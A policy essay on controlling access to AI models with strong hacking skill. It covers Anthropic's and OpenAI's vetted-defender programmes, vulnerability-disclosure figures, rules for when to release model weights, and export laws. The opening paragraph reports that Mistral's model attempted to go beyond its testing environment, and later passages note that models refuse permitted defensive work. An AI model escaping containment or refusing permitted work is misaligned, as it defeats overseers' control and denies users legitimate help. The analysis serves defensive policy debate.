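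A model can also change between the test and the release. Mistral opened Large 4 for preview on 6 October 2026, with a monitored service for the public and a private one for selected security companies and state authorities. CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model* reports that the selected testers got a version with fewer safety barriers, and that Mistral's software contained the model's attempts to go beyond its testing environment. Training continued during the preview. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that the weights published on 29 October were an upgrade, improved with the help of the testing. Unless Mistral or its partners repeated the tests on the final version, the safety results are for a weaker model than the one people can download.

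## Giving selected defenders a model first

Mistral gave selected security companies about three weeks with Large 4 before it published the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI run larger programmes for models whose weights they do not publish. How much the members of these programmes gain depends on how many fixes people install before attackers find a comparable model elsewhere.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

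Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. Members could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source programs for flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The company promised members up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

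In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also ran a separate Cyber Verification Program, which reduced refusals on its less capable models for approved security professionals. On 6 October it merged the two into one programme with three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids |
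| What it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Writing exploits, authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include Anthropic's strongest cyber models. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), says that an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red teams, professionals hired to attack systems, must also show evidence of their work, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw, and confirm that they run background checks on staff. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government. It moved the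 existing Glasswing members into the Specialized tier.

Some activities remain off limits at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, for 30 days with Mythos models, though some organisations that are already exempt can remain so. It warns that its models may refuse permitted work, even for approved users.

In August, Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate patching, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In the same announcement, Anthropic said large customers could scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. The technology site TNW (2026) reported that a person must approve each patch the product suggests.

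### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI then added higher access levels for people who could show they worked in cyber defence. Early participants included US Bank and the security company Zscaler. OpenAI also gave AISI and CAISI access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model so they could test its capabilities and safeguards. The Daybreak Blue and Red tiers followed in August.

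Individuals must have a paid account, pass a government ID check and log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that is hard to copy. OpenAI says existing members had until 1 October to get one. Organisations fill in a separate form about who they are and how they plan to use the models, and accept terms that become part of their contract.

Which safeguards OpenAI relaxes depends on the model as well as the tier. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they get Astra, OpenAI's first Critical-rated model, with its standard safeguards, so they face much the same limits on it as the public. Only Red members get reduced refusals on Astra, though OpenAI says it is working to extend these to Blue. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from internet addresses on an agreed list.

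OpenAI still monitors approved members at both tiers. Its filters can block a request or send it to another model, and members have to contact support if they think the filters have stopped clearly defensive work.

### What Glasswing has found and fixed

Most published results about Glasswing come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check the partners' figures. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

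CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, and that Anthropic's scanning found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that developers had released over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the flaws found, and that only 33 organisations supplied data.

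Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. This looks like simple scaling, since 33 organisations are roughly a sixth of the membership. The estimate would hold only if members who did not answer the survey had found about as much as those who did.

The figures for open-source software are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of them. Alan Coopersmith recorded the first figures in a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

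| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number still unpatched rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. They patched about three flaws a day over that period. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining reports, although they will rightly reject some of them.

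Code owners can patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reports that Claude Security customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in seven months with findings from stronger models. The flaws may have been easier, but the customers could fix their own code without persuading a volunteer to do it. For open-source software, access to a better model probably matters less than having someone available to write the fix.

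By one measure, the head start may already have ended, because GLM-5.3, due for release less than five months after Glasswing began, nearly matched Mythos Preview's number of full exploits on ExploitBench. ExploitBench uses known flaws, so GLM-5.3 could still be worse at finding new ones. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, out of 26,153 possible flaws.

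### What outside checks show

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. His November analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Poireault (2026) reported that number as the project's result in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

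Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 for the same date. From early September to 2 November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw in the ledger only when the disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap. Garrity complains that the company's figures do not reconcile, and he is right that readers can't tell which fixes make up the larger number. Neither figure includes most of the partners' work on their own products, so 217 is not a fair total for Glasswing.

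The quality of the findings is also uncertain. Anthropic reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, including real flaws that someone had already reported and others that the maintainer will probably not fix. In September Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that had both. Claude had rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

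The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had an even worse experience with Anthropic's new OSS Scanner. Of 34 published reports, they judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess. The scanner sends findings to maintainers who agree to receive them before anyone has checked them. This result therefore doesn't contradict the 94.2%, but it shows how much checking the service leaves to maintainers.

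VulnCheck also found 442 flaws in the public CVE catalogue that it could attribute to Anthropic, and evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That number is hard to interpret, because attackers never use most flaws, and a programme that warned maintainers in time would also leave few to exploit.

Bruce Schneier is more dismissive in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objected that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing details. The second objection is stronger, because Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos is a real improvement over Opus 4.6. However, those results also come through Anthropic, and Mozilla may have changed its methods between testing the two models.

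### Gold Eagle

When several companies scan the same software, maintainers receive duplicate reports of the same flaw. The US government set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle partly to prevent this. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced its launch on 14 July.

According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), the order tasks Gold Eagle with coordinating scanning so that participants do not duplicate work, checking that reported flaws are real, deciding which to fix first, and helping distribute patches. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury Department houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Open-source providers and operators of critical infrastructure also take part.

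At the launch, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws. It gave no figures for flaws received, patches distributed or the time between them, so the announcement is evidence of a plan but not of results. Two weeks later, another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), wrote that key questions remained open and noted that AI companies' collaboration is voluntary.

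A clearinghouse could spare maintainers duplicate and weak reports, which would help projects like curl. It would do less to ease the shortage of people to write and test fixes. The National Security Agency helps run the clearinghouse and also breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence, so a software maker outside the United States might hesitate to share details of an unpatched flaw.

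### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

wolfSSL is a library of encryption code that billions of devices use, by Anthropic's account. Mythos Preview found that an attacker could forge the certificates wolfSSL uses to check a website's identity, and it built a working exploit. With it, a criminal could have run a fake banking site that looked genuine to the customer's device. The maintainers had released a patch by 22 May, and the flaw now has the catalogue number CVE-2026-5194. Anthropic's update does not give the date of each step, but it does describe how such a flaw moves from the model to a user's device.

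The first delay comes before the maintainer knows about the flaw, while Anthropic or one of six security firms reproduces it, reassesses how serious it is, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. By November the firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. Findings lose value during this delay. In September, Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Over the next two months, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600.

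The maintainers then need time to fix the flaw. Some told Anthropic they were short of capacity and asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably includes only flaws that have been patched, which in May were 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, so it will rise as slower fixes arrive. Maintainers also have to test that a patch doesn't break the programs that rely on the library, and a rushed fix to encryption code could easily introduce a new flaw.

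The patch then helps attackers find the flaw. Anthropic normally withholds the details of a flaw for about 45 days after its patch is available, but wolfSSL is open source, so anyone can compare the old and new code on the day of release. Attackers can then find the flaw without Mythos, so the defenders' head start no longer protects users who haven't installed the fix.

For wolfSSL, that time could be long. A company that builds the library into a router or a medical device has to adopt the new version, test it with the product and send an update to customers, who then have to install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix, and warns that this does not mean the fix is widely installed. Verizon's median of 43 days for flaws already under attack is about as long as Anthropic keeps the details private.

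Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, relays Anthropic's statement that Google had patched 62 flaws reported from Anthropic's research as of Chrome 156. Google controls the browser's code, pays people to fix it and sends updates to users automatically. Early access to a strong model therefore helps Chrome's users much sooner than it helps owners of devices that contain wolfSSL.

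One of the two exploited flaws that VulnCheck found was in Ghost, software for running websites and newsletters. The flaw lets an attacker read a site's database without logging in. Everyone who runs a copy of Ghost has to install the fix, and any site without it remains open to attack.

### Who misses out, and who decides

Large companies got the first places in Glasswing, so the defenders with the most staff also got the best model. A town council with old equipment and no security team was unlikely to qualify. Supporters can reply that a fix in Firefox or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including the council. This is a good reason to start with the companies and volunteers who maintain shared software. But those fixes do not help with flaws in the council's own website, or with updates that nobody there has time to install.

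The October tiers partly addressed the needs of smaller defenders. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, with a target of two days for a decision. A security firm can also apply to use Claude on behalf of clients who don't use the model themselves. A small hospital could hire such a firm instead of joining the programme itself, if it can afford the fee.

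Defenders outside the US have less certain access. Anthropic's expansion in June reached more than 15 countries, and its guide lists passports and national identity cards as accepted identification. But the US government helps decide who gets Specialized Access. OpenAI says Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and that it can't approve accounts there under its current requirements. Defenders in those regions can still download a weaker open-weight model, as can attackers.

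Another objection is that private companies are deciding who gets protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The decisions also affect competition, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, were launch partners, and rivals without access had a weaker product.

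Published criteria make the choice of defenders less arbitrary, and since October Anthropic has told applicants what evidence it wants and how long a decision should take. Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work. That body would still have to choose who gets access, but it would not profit from the choice.

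Adding members also increases the chance of a leak. Because the models are hosted, a thief who takes over an account can use it only until Anthropic or OpenAI notices and closes it. Background checks, hardware keys and limits on user numbers all reduce the risk, but they do less to protect the results. An attacker who steals a member's list of unpatched flaws can still use it after the account is closed, whatever safeguards the model has.

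### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for vetted organisations. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic routed its users' cybersecurity requests to an older model. Within days, after reports of a jailbreak, the Trump administration used export controls to block both versions. Anthropic told customers that Mythos 5 was unavailable and apologised.

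About two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, more than 100 of them according to DW (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos models through Glasswing earlier that month, so many Glasswing members probably had to wait longer, and those outside the United States certainly did. Fable 5 stayed blocked at first, but it must have returned by mid-July, when Hugging Face's analysts were able to try a Fable model.

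The government restored access to Mythos, the more dangerous version, before Fable. It apparently trusted the checks on Mythos users more than the safeguards on Fable, which supports choosing recipients carefully. But Mythos 5 had already gone only to vetted users, and they lost access along with Fable's users.

Two weeks without the model probably did open-source software very little harm, because Anthropic already had thousands of findings waiting for review. Losing access would be much worse for a company in the middle of an attack, which may need a model within hours. It could also disrupt a team that had built its daily checks around Mythos. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

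If the jailbreak was serious, the government and Anthropic were right to use the control that hosting gave them. But they should not have cut off every user at once, with no arrangement for hospitals or power companies that depended on the model.

Defenders can also lose access without any government order. OpenAI removed some individual members from Daybreak Blue after discovering a technical fault in its identity checks. It admitted the error and told them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. A member who loses every security key must wait 48 hours to complete account recovery. An account with a second provider would help in such cases, as would the local fallback model that Hugging Face recommends.

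## Release rules tied to measured capability

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to vetted defenders. Z.ai evaluated GLM-5.3, which builds exploits almost as well, with security partners for two weeks and then published its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company set its own rules. Proposals for rules that more developers would follow differ mainly in what determines whether a developer may publish a model's weights.

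### Five triggers

The simplest trigger is a fixed capability limit. Evaluators measure what the model can do, and if it scores above the limit, the developer keeps the weights private, regardless of what other developers have published. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three approaches that grow stricter as a model's cyber skill rises. Under "Promote Access", developers release lower-risk capabilities openly and encourage defenders to use them. Under "Manage Access", they control who gets medium-risk capabilities and give certain defenders priority. Under "Deny by Default", only selected defenders get the highest-risk capabilities. The developer chooses the approach, and defenders get some access under all three.

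Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach based on safety instead of skill, in which developers can release models openly in proportion to the safety they demonstrate. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods. Most models could stay open. A model above the threshold with clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank screens applicants for its medical data. Other users could work with the model in a closed environment without access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. Letting verified researchers download a model offers less protection than giving them access to a hosted one, because a single researcher could leak the weights to everyone.

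Developers' frameworks also use fixed limits, but companies apply them unevenly. Özcan and colleagues welcomed OpenAI's 2025 decision to test its planned open-weight model against its Preparedness Framework and to delay the release, though nobody outside the company oversaw the process. Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Mistral had a framework for moderating user inputs, but none for testing for dangerous capabilities.

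Under a marginal-risk rule, evaluators measure how much a release adds to what people can already do. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered this approach in a July 2024 report on open weights, ordered by President Biden. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence on marginal risk and prepare to act, possibly by restricting access to weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets fixed limits but includes a marginal-risk exception. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements after confirming that the risks have changed and saying so publicly.

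Under a delay rule, release depends only on how much time has passed. Z.ai chose a delay of two weeks, and Mistral chose three. A milestone rule instead ties release to defenders' progress, such as the share of known flaws with fixes installed. None of the proposals described here makes release wait for a milestone, but a clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle could in principle certify that one had been met.

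Some rules use a proxy that is easier to measure than capability, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Anthropic (2026) used this proxy in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals published in June and written mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

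Compute determines only which developers the framework covers. Those developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. They would publish the results and regularly give an independent evaluator access to their best models. If the tests or the evaluation showed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, a government agency could respond. Anthropic lists possible remedies, from fines to a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, and suggests that the agency might have to ask a court to impose them.

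These remedies suit hosted models better than open ones, because nobody can recall published weights. The evaluator also conducts regular reviews, but they don't have to finish before each release, so a developer could publish weights before any outsider had judged them.

In its statement of 27 July, Anthropic calls for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, meaning the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic thinks the results should determine whether open models carry extra risk and whether that risk can be reduced. But the statement does not specify what score would stop a release or who would stop it.

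The two documents also differ on small companies. A start-up with little revenue could train a dangerous model that would be exempt under the June framework but require testing under the July statement. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a comment by a London law firm, supports a structure of thresholds with an exemption for smaller developers, but adds that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

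### One model under every rule

Suppose a laboratory finishes an open-weight model called Heron on 1 September. It scores 55 out of 100 on a test of exploit writing, the same as a closed model that another company gave to vetted defenders on 1 April. The best open-weight model already public scores 32. Heron took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Defenders have used the closed model to find 1,000 serious flaws, and users have installed the fixes for 60% of them. The limits in the table are invented, except the two compute thresholds, which appear in real laws and proposals.

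| Trigger | Rule | Who decides | What happens to Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | No public weights above 50 points | A testing institute | The weights stay private |
| Marginal risk, against public open-weight models | A release may add at most 10 points | A testing institute | The weights stay private, because Heron adds 23 |
| Marginal risk, against every existing model | A release may add at most 10 points | A testing institute | The laboratory publishes now, because Heron adds nothing |
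| Delay | Six months after the first model of equal skill | Nobody, once the rule exists | The laboratory publishes on 1 October |
| Milestone | Users have installed 90% of the fixes | A clearinghouse | The laboratory waits, with no date |
| Compute above 10²⁵ | Test the model and report the results | A regulator | The laboratory can publish after testing |
| Compute above 10²⁶ | Test the model and report the results | A regulator | The laboratory publishes now, with no duties |

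The answers range from immediate release to no release. The two marginal-risk rules disagree because they use different baselines. An ordinary criminal can't get an account for the closed model, so the public models are the right baseline for that attacker. A state that could steal the closed model would gain much less from Heron than the criminal would.

If a foreign laboratory published an equally capable model on 2 September, both marginal-risk rules would allow Heron's release, since Heron would add no capability beyond what anyone could already download. The fixed limit would still keep it private.

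GLM-5.3 is a close real example. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put the model about four months behind the leading American systems. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, a competitor, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) assessed the model's marginal risk and judged that its weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capability available to malicious actors, though defenders can benefit too.

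A fixed limit would have been unreliable for GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, it produced full exploits 12% of the time, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. A 13% limit would have blocked Mythos Preview and allowed GLM-5.3, but the difference was only six successes, so repeating the test could easily have reversed the result.

### How each rule can go wrong

Under a marginal-risk rule, each release can raise the baseline for judging the next. On ExploitBench, the best open-weight score rose from 24% for GLM-5.2 in June to 32% for Kimi K3 in July and 54% for GLM-5.3 in August. A rule that allowed an increase of up to ten points per release would have passed Kimi K3 and stopped GLM-5.3. But Z.ai could have avoided this by publishing an interim version at 42%, another at 52%, and then the finished model. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every model with the best one public on a fixed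 date, though the longer that date stayed unchanged, the more the rule would work like a fixed limit.

A fixed limit ignores what others have published. Once an equally capable model is public, withholding Heron deprives some defenders of a useful tool and stops hardly any attackers. The limit also needs a clear definition. Mishcon de Reya writes that the case against publishing weights becomes much stronger once models consistently beat human experts at attack, but in the same discussion it says that what matters is a model's closeness to the frontier. Unlike a limit based on human experts, one based on the frontier rises whenever the leading companies improve their models, so a model five months behind might never reach it.

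An exception like OpenAI's solves part of this problem, but it has the same weakness as the marginal-risk approach, because one careless developer can loosen the rule for every company that has such an exception. The developer must first confirm that the risks have changed, but this helps only if it checks honestly, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to find a change.

A release delay may end before users have installed the fixes. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 while nearly all the flaws it had found were still secret. According to news.baeke.info (2026), a site relaying Z.ai's figures, 1,097 of the flaws were of medium or high severity, and the average one had gone undiscovered for 26.6 years. Some of the affected code probably has no active maintainer, so a two-week delay would do little to get it fixed.

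A release delay's starting date matters as much as its length. AISI found open models trailing closed ones by four to seven months. If a six-month delay ran from the first model of equal skill, an open model four months behind would wait two months, and one seven months behind would not wait at all. It would be better to count from the day the developer reports the vulnerabilities its model has found, because maintainers can't start work before then. Delays are hard to dispute, and companies can plan around them.

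A milestone comes closest to measuring what protects people, but the right percentage is hard to choose. If Heron's fixes spread at the pace Qualys measured for known exploited flaws, a 60% milestone would delay release by less than a month, and a 95% milestone might delay it indefinitely. A slow supplier or a company that neglects its updates could then block an unrelated release. The rule also counts only flaws already found, and Heron might find others.

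A developer could release the weights when users have installed most of the fixes, or after a fixed maximum time if that comes first. This would reward defenders who work quickly, and the maximum time would prevent an endless wait. But somebody would have to count installed fixes, which Anthropic's dashboard does not do.

Compute is becoming a worse proxy for dangerous capability because developers can add dangerous skills without using much more of it, as Z.ai did when it built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2's base model. According to Anthropic's framework, the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and a capability threshold may eventually make sense. Model size is no better as a proxy, since Kimi K3 is far larger than anything Z.ai has released but scored well below GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test, because developers know roughly how much they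 will use before training starts.

### The law in December 2026

No major jurisdiction has settled on a release rule based on measured cyber skill. The European Union comes closest to a general rule, but bases it on compute. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from most of the documentation. Kimi K3 may not qualify, since its licence puts conditions on companies that sell access to the model.

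That exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not the weights are public. The Act does not forbid publishing weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties and ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would achieve little once people had copies.

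No U.S. federal law appears to require permission to publish model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover published weights and exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so it was partly a marginal-risk rule. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, in which AI companies take part voluntarily.

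Ten days after that order, the government blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which showed that it could still stop a release. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the Commerce Department required a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The restriction depended on who the user was, and it worked only because Anthropic hosted the models.

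The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms on it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over claims that it copied American models. American policy was instead focusing on technical defences against copying, bans on government purchases, and support for American open models.

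State laws focus on plans and reports. California's law requires developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety frameworks. None of the laws in California, New York and Illinois appears to require developers to get approval before publishing weights. Heron, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would fall outside California's law but within the European presumption of systemic risk.

China has proposed the most detailed rule. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a draft published on 16 October would require an export licence for the weights, source code and architecture of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities. The draft would also require a licence for AI technology that finds software flaws well enough to meet set benchmarks. It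 would ban exports of AI systems that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or a hosted service.

The thresholds don't match the danger very well. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and that only four, including Kimi K3, exceeded 2 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking than Kimi K3, would fall below both thresholds, though the ranking test might catch it. A developer could also keep a model just under 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid, but the draft does not specify who does the ranking, and different organisations' rankings often differ.

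The biggest gap is an exemption for technology that is already public through open-source release. It gives developers a reason to publish before the rule is final. It is unclear whether publishing new weights would itself count as an export. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, and ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open-source releases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the plan as a consultation draft on 3 December.

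The draft protects Chinese technology as well as public safety. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, analysts said the draft was meant to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies. Requiring a licence for top-ten models restricts them because they are valuable, even when they pose little danger.

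### Laboratories outside the rules

The hardest objection to all five triggers is that a release rule binds only the developers a government can reach. Some of the strongest open-weight models at cyber tasks come from three Chinese companies, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. If an American company withheld Heron while a Chinese one published an equally capable model, attackers would lose nothing and American defenders would depend on the Chinese model. Restrictions can also push users toward foreign models. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported in June that the suspension of Fable 5 had raised doubts about relying on American AI and given Z.ai a chance to gain ground.

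Anthropic acknowledged in its July statement that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. It thinks this is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, since a government may want strong hacking tools for its own spies while keeping them from everyone else. Evaluators can test a Chinese model without Beijing's consent once it is public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then the results can't stop the release.

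Chinese developers have recently shown more restraint than the objection assumes. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive skills of new models. These changes followed Beijing's draft export rules, so the policy may be working before it becomes law. But the report includes no test of how much offensive skill remains, and someone with the weights might be able to train some of it back. Older models also remain available, and CrowdStrike's researchers found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

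Chip controls don't depend on foreign cooperation. Anthropic argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and it wants to stop distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Mishcon de Reya considers computing power the only realistically enforceable control point, because chips are scarce and traceable while anyone can copy software. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese rivals slowed down, so its support for these measures deserves some caution.

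In November the Commerce Department extended the controls to rented chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that suppliers will need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences.

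Chip controls can slow the development of new AI models, but they can't undo the release of existing ones. Chinese developers have faced American chip controls since 2022 and still produced GLM-5.3. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the economist Haishi Li expects the new rule to slow Chinese AI companies but says the controls give the whole Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, adds that these chipmakers, which have struggled to meet demand, could start to catch up in 2027. Chip controls may therefore delay Chinese developers less over time.

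Resilience, the ability of systems to withstand attacks and recover from them, requires no agreement with a foreign laboratory. Anthropic's framework proposes paying engineers to work directly with water utilities, small hospitals and town governments, and setting binding patching schedules for critical infrastructure. It also proposes stockpiling equipment for power and water companies in case a destructive attack disables their systems. Mishcon de Reya reaches a similar conclusion from cryptography, where engineers design systems to be secure even if the attacker knows the algorithm.

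This reply is the strongest because it works whoever publishes the model and whichever trigger a government chooses, but it is slow. Anthropic says the most important investments take years, while open models trail closed ones by months. Its framework calls for the US cybersecurity agency and its partners to handle 10 to 100 times as many flaw reports as they do now, each within a week, but open-source maintainers already can't keep up with the reports they get.
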